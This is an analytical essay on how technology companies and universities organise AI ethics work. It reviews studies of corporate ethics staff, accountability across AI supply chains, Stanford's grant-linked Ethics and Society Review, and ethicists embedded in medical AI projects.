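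Ethics owners lacked the established methods and outside rules that employees responsible for security or legal affairs can rely on. In *Ethics Owners*, Moss and Metcalf (2020) describe the job as translating public pressure into company practices, and list six tensions that make it difficult. One is that ethics owners have information about a product's users but not about the other people it affects. For example, the developer of a navigation app can see that drivers save four minutes by cutting through a village, but villagers who can no longer cross the road safely don't appear in the data.

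Metcalf and colleagues argue that three beliefs common in Silicon Valley influence how companies handle ethical questions. Suppose a company is developing software that scores job applicants' enthusiasm from recorded interviews, and an employee asks whether anyone should judge applicants this way.

The first belief is meritocracy, the idea that people succeed because of their ability. Companies therefore assume that talented engineers will also make good ethical decisions if given a code or a checklist. The engineers might tick a box to confirm that applicants consented to the recording, without asking the applicants whether they felt able to refuse.

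Technological solutionism is the belief that every problem has a technical fix. For example, the engineers might find that the software gives men higher scores than women, then adjust it until the averages match. The software would be fairer in one respect, but the company would still be scoring people's enthusiasm.

Under market fundamentalism, the market determines what is worth doing, so an ethical proposal has to pay for itself. One interviewee said that ethics never makes a company money but can save it a lot. A manager might compare the expected sales of the software with the cost of a scandal. If applicants never learn that software scored them, a scandal is less likely, which weakens the business case for dropping the product even though the secrecy gives the employee more reason to object.

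An ethics team can end up making a business case. In a memo about Bing Image Creator, Microsoft's team described the harm to artists largely as a risk to the artists' brands and to Microsoft's. The researchers may have cared more about the artists than about Microsoft's brand, but they chose an argument that their managers were used to acting on.

Metcalf and colleagues warn that a completed checklist can give the illusion that a company has finished with ethics. The warning is fair but applies to only some uses of checklists. Pilots use them because they guard well against mistakes that people already know about but tend to forget. A checklist could remind the voice assistant's designer to test it with people who stammer. It would help much less in deciding whether to sell the interview software, because that decision doesn't depend on anything the engineers forgot.

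The same study found that companies learn about ethics mainly from one another's public failures, because they rarely discuss products they chose not to launch. A new ethics owner can therefore read about many scandals but few cases in which a colleague objected successfully.

### Why ethics staff rarely stop a launch

For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020), Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people at 19 organizations, mostly in the United States. Eleven worked on AI ethics as volunteers, outside their official jobs, and 14 worked alone. The interviewees most often said their organizations acted only under outside pressure, such as bad publicity or the threat of regulation. Some tried to create that pressure in advance by asking in meetings what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative news organization, found out. Several companies set up full-time teams only after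 volunteers had investigated possible bias in a model about to go into use.

For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people, most of whom worked or had worked on AI ethics at technology companies. Product teams were usually friendly. But product managers controlled the schedule and the budget, and their superiors judged them on launches and on figures such as revenue or monthly users. Ethics staff couldn't require a change, so they had to persuade a product manager to spend time or money on something that might delay the launch.

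Teams often consulted ethics workers late, for example after training a model but before releasing it. Any serious objection then meant a lot of work just before a deadline. The interviewees reported better experiences when they joined at the start, which agrees with what Lipner and Howard found about security. But they can join at the start only if somebody invites them. One director, who did not work on ethics, told Ali and colleagues that he had never needed to consult his company's fairness team and that fairness issues rarely came up, although outside researchers had repeatedly criticized the company for racial bias in its algorithms.

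The demand for measurable evidence also put ethics staff at a disadvantage. An intern at a company that made its money from users' attention had to find evidence that it would lose more by letting harmful material spread than by slowing it. He saw no such evidence while he was there. The company didn't need equally strong evidence to carry on as before. When ethics staff offered a way to measure fairness, engineers reasonably asked what score they had to reach, but often no law or agreed standard set one.

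Ethics staff had no formal authority, so they depended on people they knew. One staff member avoided the words "ethics" and "fairness" and told teams she was there to help them make a better product. This approach works when the product manager would also consider the change an improvement, as with the voice assistant. It works less well for the interview software, where the objection is to the product itself.

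Reorganizations especially damage this informal influence. The intern had three bosses in three months. An employee with the authority to require a safety test keeps it when her manager changes, but one who relied on a friendly engineer has to start again. When Microsoft moved most of the ethics and society team elsewhere in October 2022, those staff may have kept their skills but lost much of their influence.

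These studies don't show how often companies ignore their ethics staff. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people, and many declined, some because they had signed confidentiality agreements. The people who agreed may have been unusually frustrated, or those with the worst experiences may have been afraid to talk. In a survey they cite, 80% of algorithm auditors said they had made recommendations that nobody carried out. That 80% would include an auditor who had 49 recommendations carried out and one ignored, so the figure doesn't measure how often recommendations are ignored.

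Rakova and colleagues also held a workshop, where several groups proposed giving people at many levels, from individual employees to board members, the power to stop an AI project without being overruled. This would solve the problem of authority but could easily stop too many projects. If ten people can each stop a project, and each independently objects to one project in ten, 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of projects will go ahead. Their objections would probably overlap, so the real figure would be higher, but a company would still have to decide whose veto counts and on what grounds.

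### Responsibility that always belongs to someone else

Most of these ethics staff worked for companies that could at least see the whole product, but many AI systems combine parts from several organizations. For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 people who worked on AI at companies, at universities and on open-source projects. Nearly all accepted that AI could cause harm, but they usually thought preventing that harm was a job for someone earlier or later in the supply chain.

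A researcher who had developed a general method for improving models compared himself to someone who makes pipe-making equipment. A customer might use the pipe for gun barrels, but the equipment maker hadn't made the gun. Another engineer had built a translation demo from existing components. He didn't take full responsibility for the underlying framework, because it was an open-source project. Nor did he take full responsibility for biased translations, because the client who deployed the service would have final responsibility.

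The technical lead at a company that made virtual reality software for defense clients said that program managers acted as a buffer between him and the users. He was glad of this and thought he shouldn't talk to customers at all. He also worried about depending on Facebook's headsets because he didn't trust Facebook.

Widder and Nafus trace this attitude partly to modularity, citing Dijkstra and Parnas. In a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, they explained that modularity breaks up the knowledge people need to think about ethics. To judge whether her module will hurt someone, a programmer may need the facts that information hiding keeps from her.

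One of their examples is a component that detects people near the fence of a power plant. It might start as academic research, become part of a free software library, and reach the plant through a systems integrator, a company that combines parts from different suppliers. They don't describe an accident, but one could happen like this:

1. A researcher publishes a model that finds people in photographs. She reports accurately that it detects 95% of them in a standard test, in which nearly everyone is standing or walking.
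2. Volunteers add the model to a free library, with a link to her paper. They can't know who will download it.
3. The integrator trains the model further on footage from the plant's own cameras. Its staff walk along the fence by day and by night, and the system detects them every time. The contract asks for a system that detects intruders.
4. The plant's manager is pleased with the system and stops the hourly foot patrols, which were there to look for intruders.
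5. One night in January, a maintenance worker slips near the fence and breaks his leg. The system doesn't recognize a person lying in the snow, and nobody finds him until morning.

The researcher described her test honestly, the volunteers linked to it, the integrator met its contract, and the manager relied on a system that had passed its tests. The patrols had also protected people who were hurt outside, though nobody had listed this as one of their duties. The integrator could have found the problem by asking what the plant would stop doing once it had the cameras. But that question is about staffing, and the integrator's engineers would probably have considered it outside their job.

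A contract like the one that could have saved Mars Polar Lander might have helped here too. If the researcher had documented that the model reliably detects only upright people, the manager might have kept the patrols. But she would have had to guess that posture would matter to someone she had never met.

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) notes that a risk can arise from how different suppliers' technologies interact, and may not appear until someone puts the system into use. It proposes allocating responsibility according to each party's contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm, while the regulated user remains primarily responsible. At the power plant, the company that runs it would bear most of the responsibility, because only its staff knew about the patrols. The integrator would bear some because it never tested the system on a person lying down.

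Hopkins, Struckman and colleagues (2025), in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, describe the usual result as a "nobody's fault" environment, in which each company can plausibly blame another. They also say that AI supply chains lack the modularity of conventional ones. This is compatible with the view of Widder and Nafus, who blame modularity, because engineers divide the work as if the parts were independent even though their effects on people are not.

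### Ethics that fits in a module

Widder and Nafus found that engineers paid most attention to ethical issues they could treat as a module. Bias and privacy often qualified, because laws and well-known scandals had given people a shared way to discuss them. One military researcher worried about measurable bias in weapons software, but less about how his customers chose whom to target.

Other ethical work often went to people with little status or relevant knowledge. One team had a contractor write the first version of a model card, which describes a model's intended uses and limitations. At another company, engineers usually filled in the ethics assessments, although a researcher who regularly talked to customers thought he might have more to contribute than they did.

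Some of the people interviewed did act on their concerns. A client asked one engineer's team for what it called object tracking. When she looked at the video, she saw garment workers who started at six in the morning and finished at nine at night, and she realized the system would report them for taking breaks. Her team kept giving the project a low priority until the client went away. Another team removed features that would have made it easy to turn its face-detection software into software for identifying people. Anyone could still build that, but it would take more work.

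Widder and Nafus suggest three ways forward. Companies could keep the present division of labor but let each party add what it knows to a model card that is passed along with the component. They could strengthen the links between companies, for example by having customers ask suppliers how they obtained their data and what they paid the people who labeled it. Or they could give up modularity and build each system together with the people it will affect. In one such project, developers met weekly with community health workers for 19 months, and less often for another six, to create a patient intake form.

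The last approach would probably have revealed what the foot patrols were for, but few customers could afford it for every component. Asking suppliers better questions is cheaper and would catch some of the same problems. In the power plant's case, though, the customer had the missing information, so the supplier would have had to ask for it.

The study is good evidence of how engineers talk about responsibility, but weaker evidence that modularity causes them to disown it. Widder and Nafus didn't interview a comparison group of engineers who built whole systems by themselves, and people in many jobs say that a problem belongs to another department. Some of the engineers were also partly right, because someone who writes a general tool for training models can't investigate everyone who uses it.

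### The case for making it someone's job

In Marketplace's *Tech companies should make it someone's job to think about ethics*, Moss argues that companies should employ people to imagine the worst uses of a product and its effects on people who don't use it. An integrator's ethics owner could have asked about the patrols, because finding out what a system replaces would have been part of her job. If she had worked on ten such systems, she would also remember what went wrong with the earlier ones, while each project's engineers might be seeing the problem for the first time.

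A named ethics owner also gives employees someone to call. The engineer who watched the garment workers could have taken the video to an owner with the power to turn the client away, instead of relying on her team to work slowly. *No One to Blame* (2026) reports that when several roles or teams in an organization share responsibility, it can become impossible to identify anyone answerable for a harmful result. *What's my role?* (2024) proposes designing responsibility into an organization by defining who has which role while it develops a system.

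The experience of privacy officers suggests that such a job can work. Rakova and colleagues summarize earlier research by Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan, who recommended getting privacy onto the board's agenda, appointing a professional to work across departments, and building expertise in each business unit. They also found that vague rules could strengthen privacy officers, because companies had to rely on the officers' judgment about what the rules required. This is encouraging for ethics, where the rules are even vaguer.

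But privacy officers also have legal backing. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires some organizations to appoint a data protection officer who reports to the highest level of management. The organization may not dismiss or penalize the officer for doing the job. The officer can't veto a product, but a manager who ignores her advice risks a fine from a regulator, while ignoring an ethics owner may risk only bad publicity.

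Giving a problem an owner can also encourage everyone else to stop thinking about it. Ali and colleagues found that some product teams tried to hand all ethics work to the ethics staff, who knew much less about how the product worked. Microsoft deliberately kept its central security team small to prevent this. The owner may also take the blame for decisions she had no power to make. One man who had started his company's ethics program left because he expected to have to report any serious problem himself, without protection.

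There appears to be no published count of how many companies employed ethics owners in 2025 or 2026, or of how often those people changed a product. A count of jobs would be of limited use anyway, since Microsoft could report more people working on responsible AI while closing the team that did it full-time. A more useful record would include each recommendation a company's ethics staff made, how far the product had progressed by then, and what the product team did about it. Even then, a year without a delayed launch could mean that teams took advice early or that they ignored it, so someone would have to read the recommendations to tell which.

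## Stanford's ethics review and embedded ethics

Ethics staff at technology companies usually have to persuade a product manager to give them time. An ethics panel at Stanford University had more leverage in 2020, because researchers who had won certain AI grants couldn't receive the money until the panel finished reviewing their plans. Other universities have put philosophers into computing courses or made ethicists working members of research teams. An ethicist on the team can watch people build a project for months, whereas a panel learns about it mainly from a few written pages.

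### What a research ethics board leaves out

Stanford already had an institutional review board, the type of committee American universities use to vet research on people. These boards grew out of scandals such as the Tuskegee study, in which government researchers observed hundreds of Black men with syphilis without treating them, so the rules protect research participants. *ESR* (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021) quotes the federal instruction that a board "should not consider possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research".

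Suppose engineers want 20 volunteers to wear a sensor that detects stress at work. An institutional review board will ask whether the volunteers have consented and where the engineers will store the data, but not what happens if an employer buys the sensor to find out who is coping badly. If the engineers use only other people's published recordings, the board may decline to review the project because it doesn't count as research on human subjects.

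There is a case for the restriction, since a board that had to consider every possible use of a discovery could find a reason to stop almost anything. But the restriction also leaves most AI research without ethical review. Microsoft Research has considered harm to communities as well as to participants since 2013, a practice that Bernstein and colleagues describe as rare.

### Holding the money

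The Ethics and Society Review, or ESR, worked with a Stanford institute that was giving out AI grants. Its procedure had five steps:

1. Researchers attached a statement to their grant proposal, usually about a page long for a small grant. They described the risks to society, to particular groups and to the rest of the world. They also had to name principles for reducing those risks and explain how their design would follow them.
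2. The institute judged the proposals on scientific merit and sent the panel the ones it wanted to fund.
3. At least two professors read each proposal, one from a related field and one from a different one. They wrote comments and scored their concern from 1 to 5, though the researchers didn't see the score.
4. The panel met to discuss the most worrying proposals. It passed some and asked the other researchers to respond to its comments.
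5. The panel's chairs wrote to those researchers or met them until they had a plan the panel could support. The panel then made its recommendation, and the institute decided whether to release the money.

The organizers added the requirement about design after reading early statements in which researchers named a risk and then argued that it was unlikely.

One of the larger proposals was for AI tutors. The panel asked whose data the tutors would learn from, whether schools would use the tutors to replace teachers, and how they would behave if designed to keep students engaged. Suppose extra attention raises one student's chance of finishing a course from 60% to 90%, and another's from 10% to 20%. A tutor designed to maximize the number who finish will help the first student, who was already more likely to finish, because the gain is 30 points rather than 10. Poorer students, who drop out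 more often, could end up with the least help.

The researchers promised to design the tutors for classrooms with a teacher present, to test them with diverse groups, and to consult experts on fairness in education throughout the project. A promise to consult experts doesn't solve the problem, but the researchers could still change the tutors' goal because they hadn't built them yet.

The panel also reviewed a real proposal for a workplace stress sensor. The researchers had mentioned oppressive employers and promised to take privacy seriously, but gave no details. When the panel asked for specific features, they explained how they would protect the data, but not what anyone should do once a company was selling the sensor. They finally agreed to describe the privacy features, and why they mattered, in every paper about the project, and the panel accepted this. The papers may influence other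 engineers, but an employer can buy a sensor without reading them.

### Influence, as the researchers reported it

In its first year, the panel reviewed 41 proposals, six for large grants and 35 for small "seed" grants. It asked the researchers on all six large projects and ten of the small ones to respond, and eventually supported every proposal.

Bernstein and colleagues surveyed the leaders of the 35 seed projects, and 23 projects responded. 58% of respondents said the review had influenced the design of their research, and all were willing to go through it again, but 37% of those whose proposals had passed without further questions would do so only if they had to.

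The 58% excludes the 12 projects that didn't answer. The true share could be anywhere from about 38%, if the review influenced none of them, to about 72%, if it influenced all of them. The interviews also suggest that the influence was often modest. Only four of the 16 researchers interviewed could name a specific change, though one of them was considering rebuilding a whole project, on buildings and well-being, around privacy. Six were too early in their projects to name a change but expected some effect, and five saw none. The remaining researcher had already collected the data that the panel asked about, so even a review before funding can come too late.

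The survey had no comparison group, so it could not show what the researchers would have done without the review. All of them had won a grant and might want another, and a few had applied partly because of the ethics review. Most respondents (73%) thought the review made public criticism of their project less likely, which is a reason to like it even if it doesn't make the research less harmful.

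The panel's written comments are better evidence because they don't depend on anyone's memory. On 26 of the 35 seed projects, panelists raised a risk that the researchers hadn't mentioned. But they offered a way to reduce a risk only six times and suggested a collaborator only twice. One medical researcher complained that the panel hadn't helped with the hard part, deciding how much each problem mattered.

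A funder could learn more by asking applicants for a detailed design before any ethics review, then randomly choosing which of the less worrying proposals to send to the panel. A year later, assessors who didn't know which projects the panel had seen could compare the designs.

### Review at publication

Researchers may also face ethical questions when they try to publish. In 2020 NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, began requiring authors to include a section on their work's "broader impact", and ethics experts reviewed papers that the technical reviewers had flagged. *Atomist or holist?* describes how the practice spread to other conferences, including one on computer vision that in 2022 strongly encouraged authors to discuss social consequences. It also lists many weaknesses of the practice, including a lack of guidance and the biases of authors and reviewers.

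Bernstein and colleagues thought such requirements were worthwhile but objected that they apply only at the end of the research. By the time the stress sensor's designers submit a paper, they have chosen the hardware, collected the data and trained the model. They can easily add a paragraph about oppressive employers, but they are unlikely to start again. If the conference rejects the paper, they can still post it online.

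A conference does have one advantage over Stanford's panel, because it can examine what the researchers did, while the panel saw only what they planned to do. Dawson, Lignou and colleagues (2019), in *Why research ethics should add retrospective review*, argued that approval before research begins is not enough, partly because some researchers treat it as a box to tick, and proposed adding a review afterward. Stanford's organizers were similarly arranging for researchers to report ethical developments in their annual grant reports. The panel could then ask the designers of the AI tutor which students the tutor was helping.

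### Ethicists in classes and laboratories

Harvard's Embedded EthiCS program, which the computer scientist Barbara Grosz helped found, teaches ethics to students long before anyone applies for a grant. Philosophers prepare short ethics modules and teach them inside ordinary computing courses. For example, students might discuss privacy in the same week they learn to combine two databases. A programmer who remembers that class can recognize a privacy problem on the job without someone else pointing it out.

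In *Embedded ethics* (2022), McLennan, Fiske and colleagues welcome such courses but doubt they will be enough, because applying ethical principles to a wide range of real cases takes intensive training. They want ethicists to join the teams that develop medical AI, an idea McLennan and others first proposed in 2020. The ethicist would meet the developers regularly from the beginning, even when nobody had noticed a problem, and would need a basic understanding of the technology and the relevant medicine. The team would decide in advance who makes the final decisions and how to handle disagreements. One option is to copy hospitals, where an ethicist advises on a difficult case but someone else decides. In a development team, the lead developer would make the decision.

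*Embedded Ethics in Practice* (Willem, Fritzsche and colleagues, 2024) describes seven health projects in which researchers from the Technical University of Munich and elsewhere tried this approach. In one, called METHAD, two software engineers, an ethicist and a doctor built a program to advise on moral dilemmas in hospitals, such as whether to go ahead with a treatment. They looked for relevant facts that such a program might leave out. They decided that it shouldn't consider life expectancy alone, so they gave it an input for the patient's likely quality of life after treatment.

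An operation might give an elderly man six more months, all of them on a ventilator. If the program's only input is how long he will live, the doctor cannot record the ventilator, and the program will treat the six months like any others. To avoid this kind of gap, Willem and colleagues advise including an input when in doubt, because it is easier to remove an unnecessary one later than to do without a necessary one.

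Ethical analysis clearly shaped this design, but the ethicist may not deserve all the credit. Willem and colleagues don't describe what the engineers would have built alone, and the doctor could also have thought of quality of life.

In another of the projects, embedded researchers studied how neuroscientists dealt with patients in trials of brain implants. They found it wasn't clear what would happen when a trial ended, including who would maintain the implants. They concluded that such trials need exit plans and identified who should help write them. The neuroscientists might never have mentioned this problem in a one-page statement, because they would have been thinking about the trial itself.

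### What evaluators have measured

Most of the evidence about embedded ethics comes from people who practice it. Willem and colleagues recommend nine methods that helped in their own projects, including interviews, workshops and checks for bias, but they could not compare those projects with similar ones that had no ethicist.

A 2025 review of 4D PICTURE, a European project on cancer care, has the same limitation. In *Ethical Design of Data-Driven Decision Support Tools for Improving Cancer Care*, the project's ethicists set out 13 ethical challenges and report adding environmental sustainability, which was not in the original plan. They held a session on it and asked each part of the project to present how it would address it. This shows that they could influence the agenda, but not whether the presentations led anyone to use less energy.

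*Ethical Knowledge, Challenges, and Institutional Strategies Among Medical AI Developers and Researchers* (2026) reports focus groups in which developers suggested including bioethicists in research teams. This is evidence that developers want ethicists on their teams, which matters because an unwelcome ethicist won't learn much. It doesn't show that the resulting products are better.

*Machine learning for precision medicine* describes a more promising way to measure the effect on people's work. To study whether imagining other people's perspectives encourages AI developers to consider ethics, its researchers gave groups of developers a design task and observed what came up, instead of relying on direct questions. People often find it hard to explain their ethical beliefs on demand and may give answers that make them look good. Both problems could have affected Stanford's survey. Researchers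 could use the same kind of exercise to compare developers who have worked with an ethicist with similar developers who haven't.

There is less to report about teaching. *Teaching postsecondary students about the ethics of artificial intelligence* (Hillis, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2025) is a plan for a review of research on such courses. The review should make the courses easier to compare, but a student's exam answer would still be weak evidence of what she will do under deadline pressure five years later.

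### A form or a meeting

The two approaches have different strengths.

| | Stanford's panel | An embedded ethicist |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Before the researchers receive the money | From planning to publication |
| Independence | Outside the project, but at the same university | Works closely with the developers and may depend on them for a salary |
| Expertise | Several disciplines, with limited time for each project | Usually one person, who gets to know the project well |
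| Cost | A few professors' time | At least one full-time post for a thorough job |
| Risk of capture | Panelists may go easy on colleagues | The ethicist may come to share the team's assumptions |

Embedding ethicists in projects takes far more staff time than reviewing proposals. If two professors each spend two hours on a proposal, reading 41 proposals takes 164 hours, or about a month of one person's work, before any meetings or correspondence. Willem and colleagues recommend at least one full-time post for the length of a project, which would mean at least 41 ethicists for 41 projects. They acknowledge that this is a serious limitation, particularly in poorer countries, and advise projects with less money to involve an ethicist only at selected stages.

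Whether the extra effort is worthwhile depends on how much the ethicist needs to know. Stanford's one-page statement is a thin interface between engineering and ethics, the kind Dijkstra wanted between disciplines in *On the role of scientific thought*. The statement was enough for the AI tutor because the risk came from the tutor's goal, which can be stated in a sentence, and a professor of education could spot the problem without reading any code.

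Other ethical problems depend on details that don't exist when researchers apply for a grant. The 4D PICTURE team is designing a map that shows patients the possible courses of their treatment. For some slow-growing prostate cancers, it can be best to monitor the tumor and postpone treatment, because treatment often causes complications. The project's ethicists point out that people tend to divide their attention equally among the options in front of them. Monitoring would therefore get half of a patient's attention if the map offers monitoring or treatment, but only a third if it offers monitoring, surgery or radiotherapy, although the medical facts are the same. The ethicists suggest that a map might first offer the choice between monitoring and treatment, then show the different treatments.

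An ethicist who sees a draft of the map can raise this in a meeting, while a panel that reads "we will help patients understand their options" would have no reason to bring it up.

The 4D PICTURE ethicists describe cooperation between disciplines as a "trading zone", where people with different vocabularies and values must negotiate a shared understanding. Someone who knows more than one of the fields can help, whether a nurse or an ethicist. Negotiating that understanding takes much more conversation than Dijkstra's thin interface would allow.

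A panel also has to trust researchers about technical matters. Panelists asked one team studying sea levels how it would share its findings with nearby indigenous communities. The researcher replied that being near an ice sheet didn't affect some communities' sea level more than others', and the panel dropped the question. The researcher appreciated this respect for expertise. But a panel that accepts such answers will sometimes accept a wrong one, which an ethicist who had worked in the field for a year would be better able to recognize.

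### Staying independent

Working closely with a team can also make it harder to ask whether the project should exist. The 4D PICTURE ethicists warn that someone in their position may neglect larger questions, such as how much influence technology companies should have over health care. *Reflections on Putting AI Ethics into Practice* observes that embedded ethics takes its problems from the engineering process. An ethicist on the stress sensor project could spend a year improving how it protects employees' data without asking whether an employer should measure their stress.

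McLennan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has settled who would pay embedded ethicists, and that some will work alongside people with far more power than they have. They give the example of Timnit Gebru, an AI ethics researcher whose departure from Google in 2020 followed a dispute over a research paper.

People who study ethics inside a company may also have an interest in the results. In *Epistemic Trust as a Mechanism for Ethics Integration*, Lange, Keeling and colleagues (2026) draw lessons from 70 workshops on moral imagination. They disclose that they all worked for Google or Google DeepMind during the research and that three of them own stock in its parent company. Their findings may be sound, but it would help if someone without that connection repeated the study.

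Stanford's panel was more independent, though not completely. Its members might run into the researchers they reviewed, so their first comments were anonymous and the chairs handled any further discussion. One organizer, a dean who supervised some of the researchers and panelists, took no part in analyzing the data from the survey, interviews and reviews.

Interviewees disagreed about how much power such a panel should have. Eleven agreed to some extent that it should be able to reject an especially troubling proposal, though five of these strongly preferred that it first try to improve the proposal. Engineers were more hesitant, and one worried that funders would start scoring proposals for social good as well as scientific merit. At least one panelist wanted to veto several projects. In response to concerns about academic freedom, Bernstein and colleagues said that researchers could still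 seek money elsewhere, but they acknowledged that this answer would be weaker if many funders adopted the same process.

### Using both

A university could use a panel to decide which projects need an ethicist. Stanford's panel asked for a response on 16 of the 41 proposals it reviewed. If one ethicist could serve four projects, those 16 would need four ethicists, compared with 41 if every project had its own. They would know each project less well than a full-time team member would, but much better than a panel that had read a few pages.

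The university would have to keep the embedded ethicist's role separate from the review panel's. McLennan and colleagues don't want embedded ethicists to govern a project, because they think this would discourage open discussion. If the ethicist on the stress sensor team reported every doubt to the panel that controlled its funding, the engineers might stop mentioning their doubts. It would be better if the engineers wrote their own annual report and the panel asked for evidence, such as test results. Microsoft similarly divided its security work between advisers and a final review.

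*A Novel Pathway for Integrating Ethics into Digital Technology Design* (2026) proposes that ethicists work with designers but remain independent, ideally without being direct employees. The paper is based on work with technology for older people. A university could keep its ethicists independent by paying them from a central fund, so that an engineer who disliked their advice couldn't end their jobs.

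Training can also help reviewers and engineers understand each other. *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (2026) describes exercises in which the same people first review a fictional project and then take the role of its engineers. As engineers, they trace each ethical problem to the design decisions that caused it and choose corrective measures. Stanford's panelists might have benefited from this, since they offered far more criticisms than solutions.

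A panel can also use what ethicists learn inside a team to improve its forms. Many researchers at Stanford wanted more specific questions, though one feared that statements would start to follow a template. After the first year, the organizers added a list of common problems and possible remedies to the instructions. Drawing on the work on cancer care, the panel could also ask anyone designing a tool that presents medical choices how many options patients will see at once. A designer could answer in one line, and a panelist who had never seen the tool would know what to ask next.
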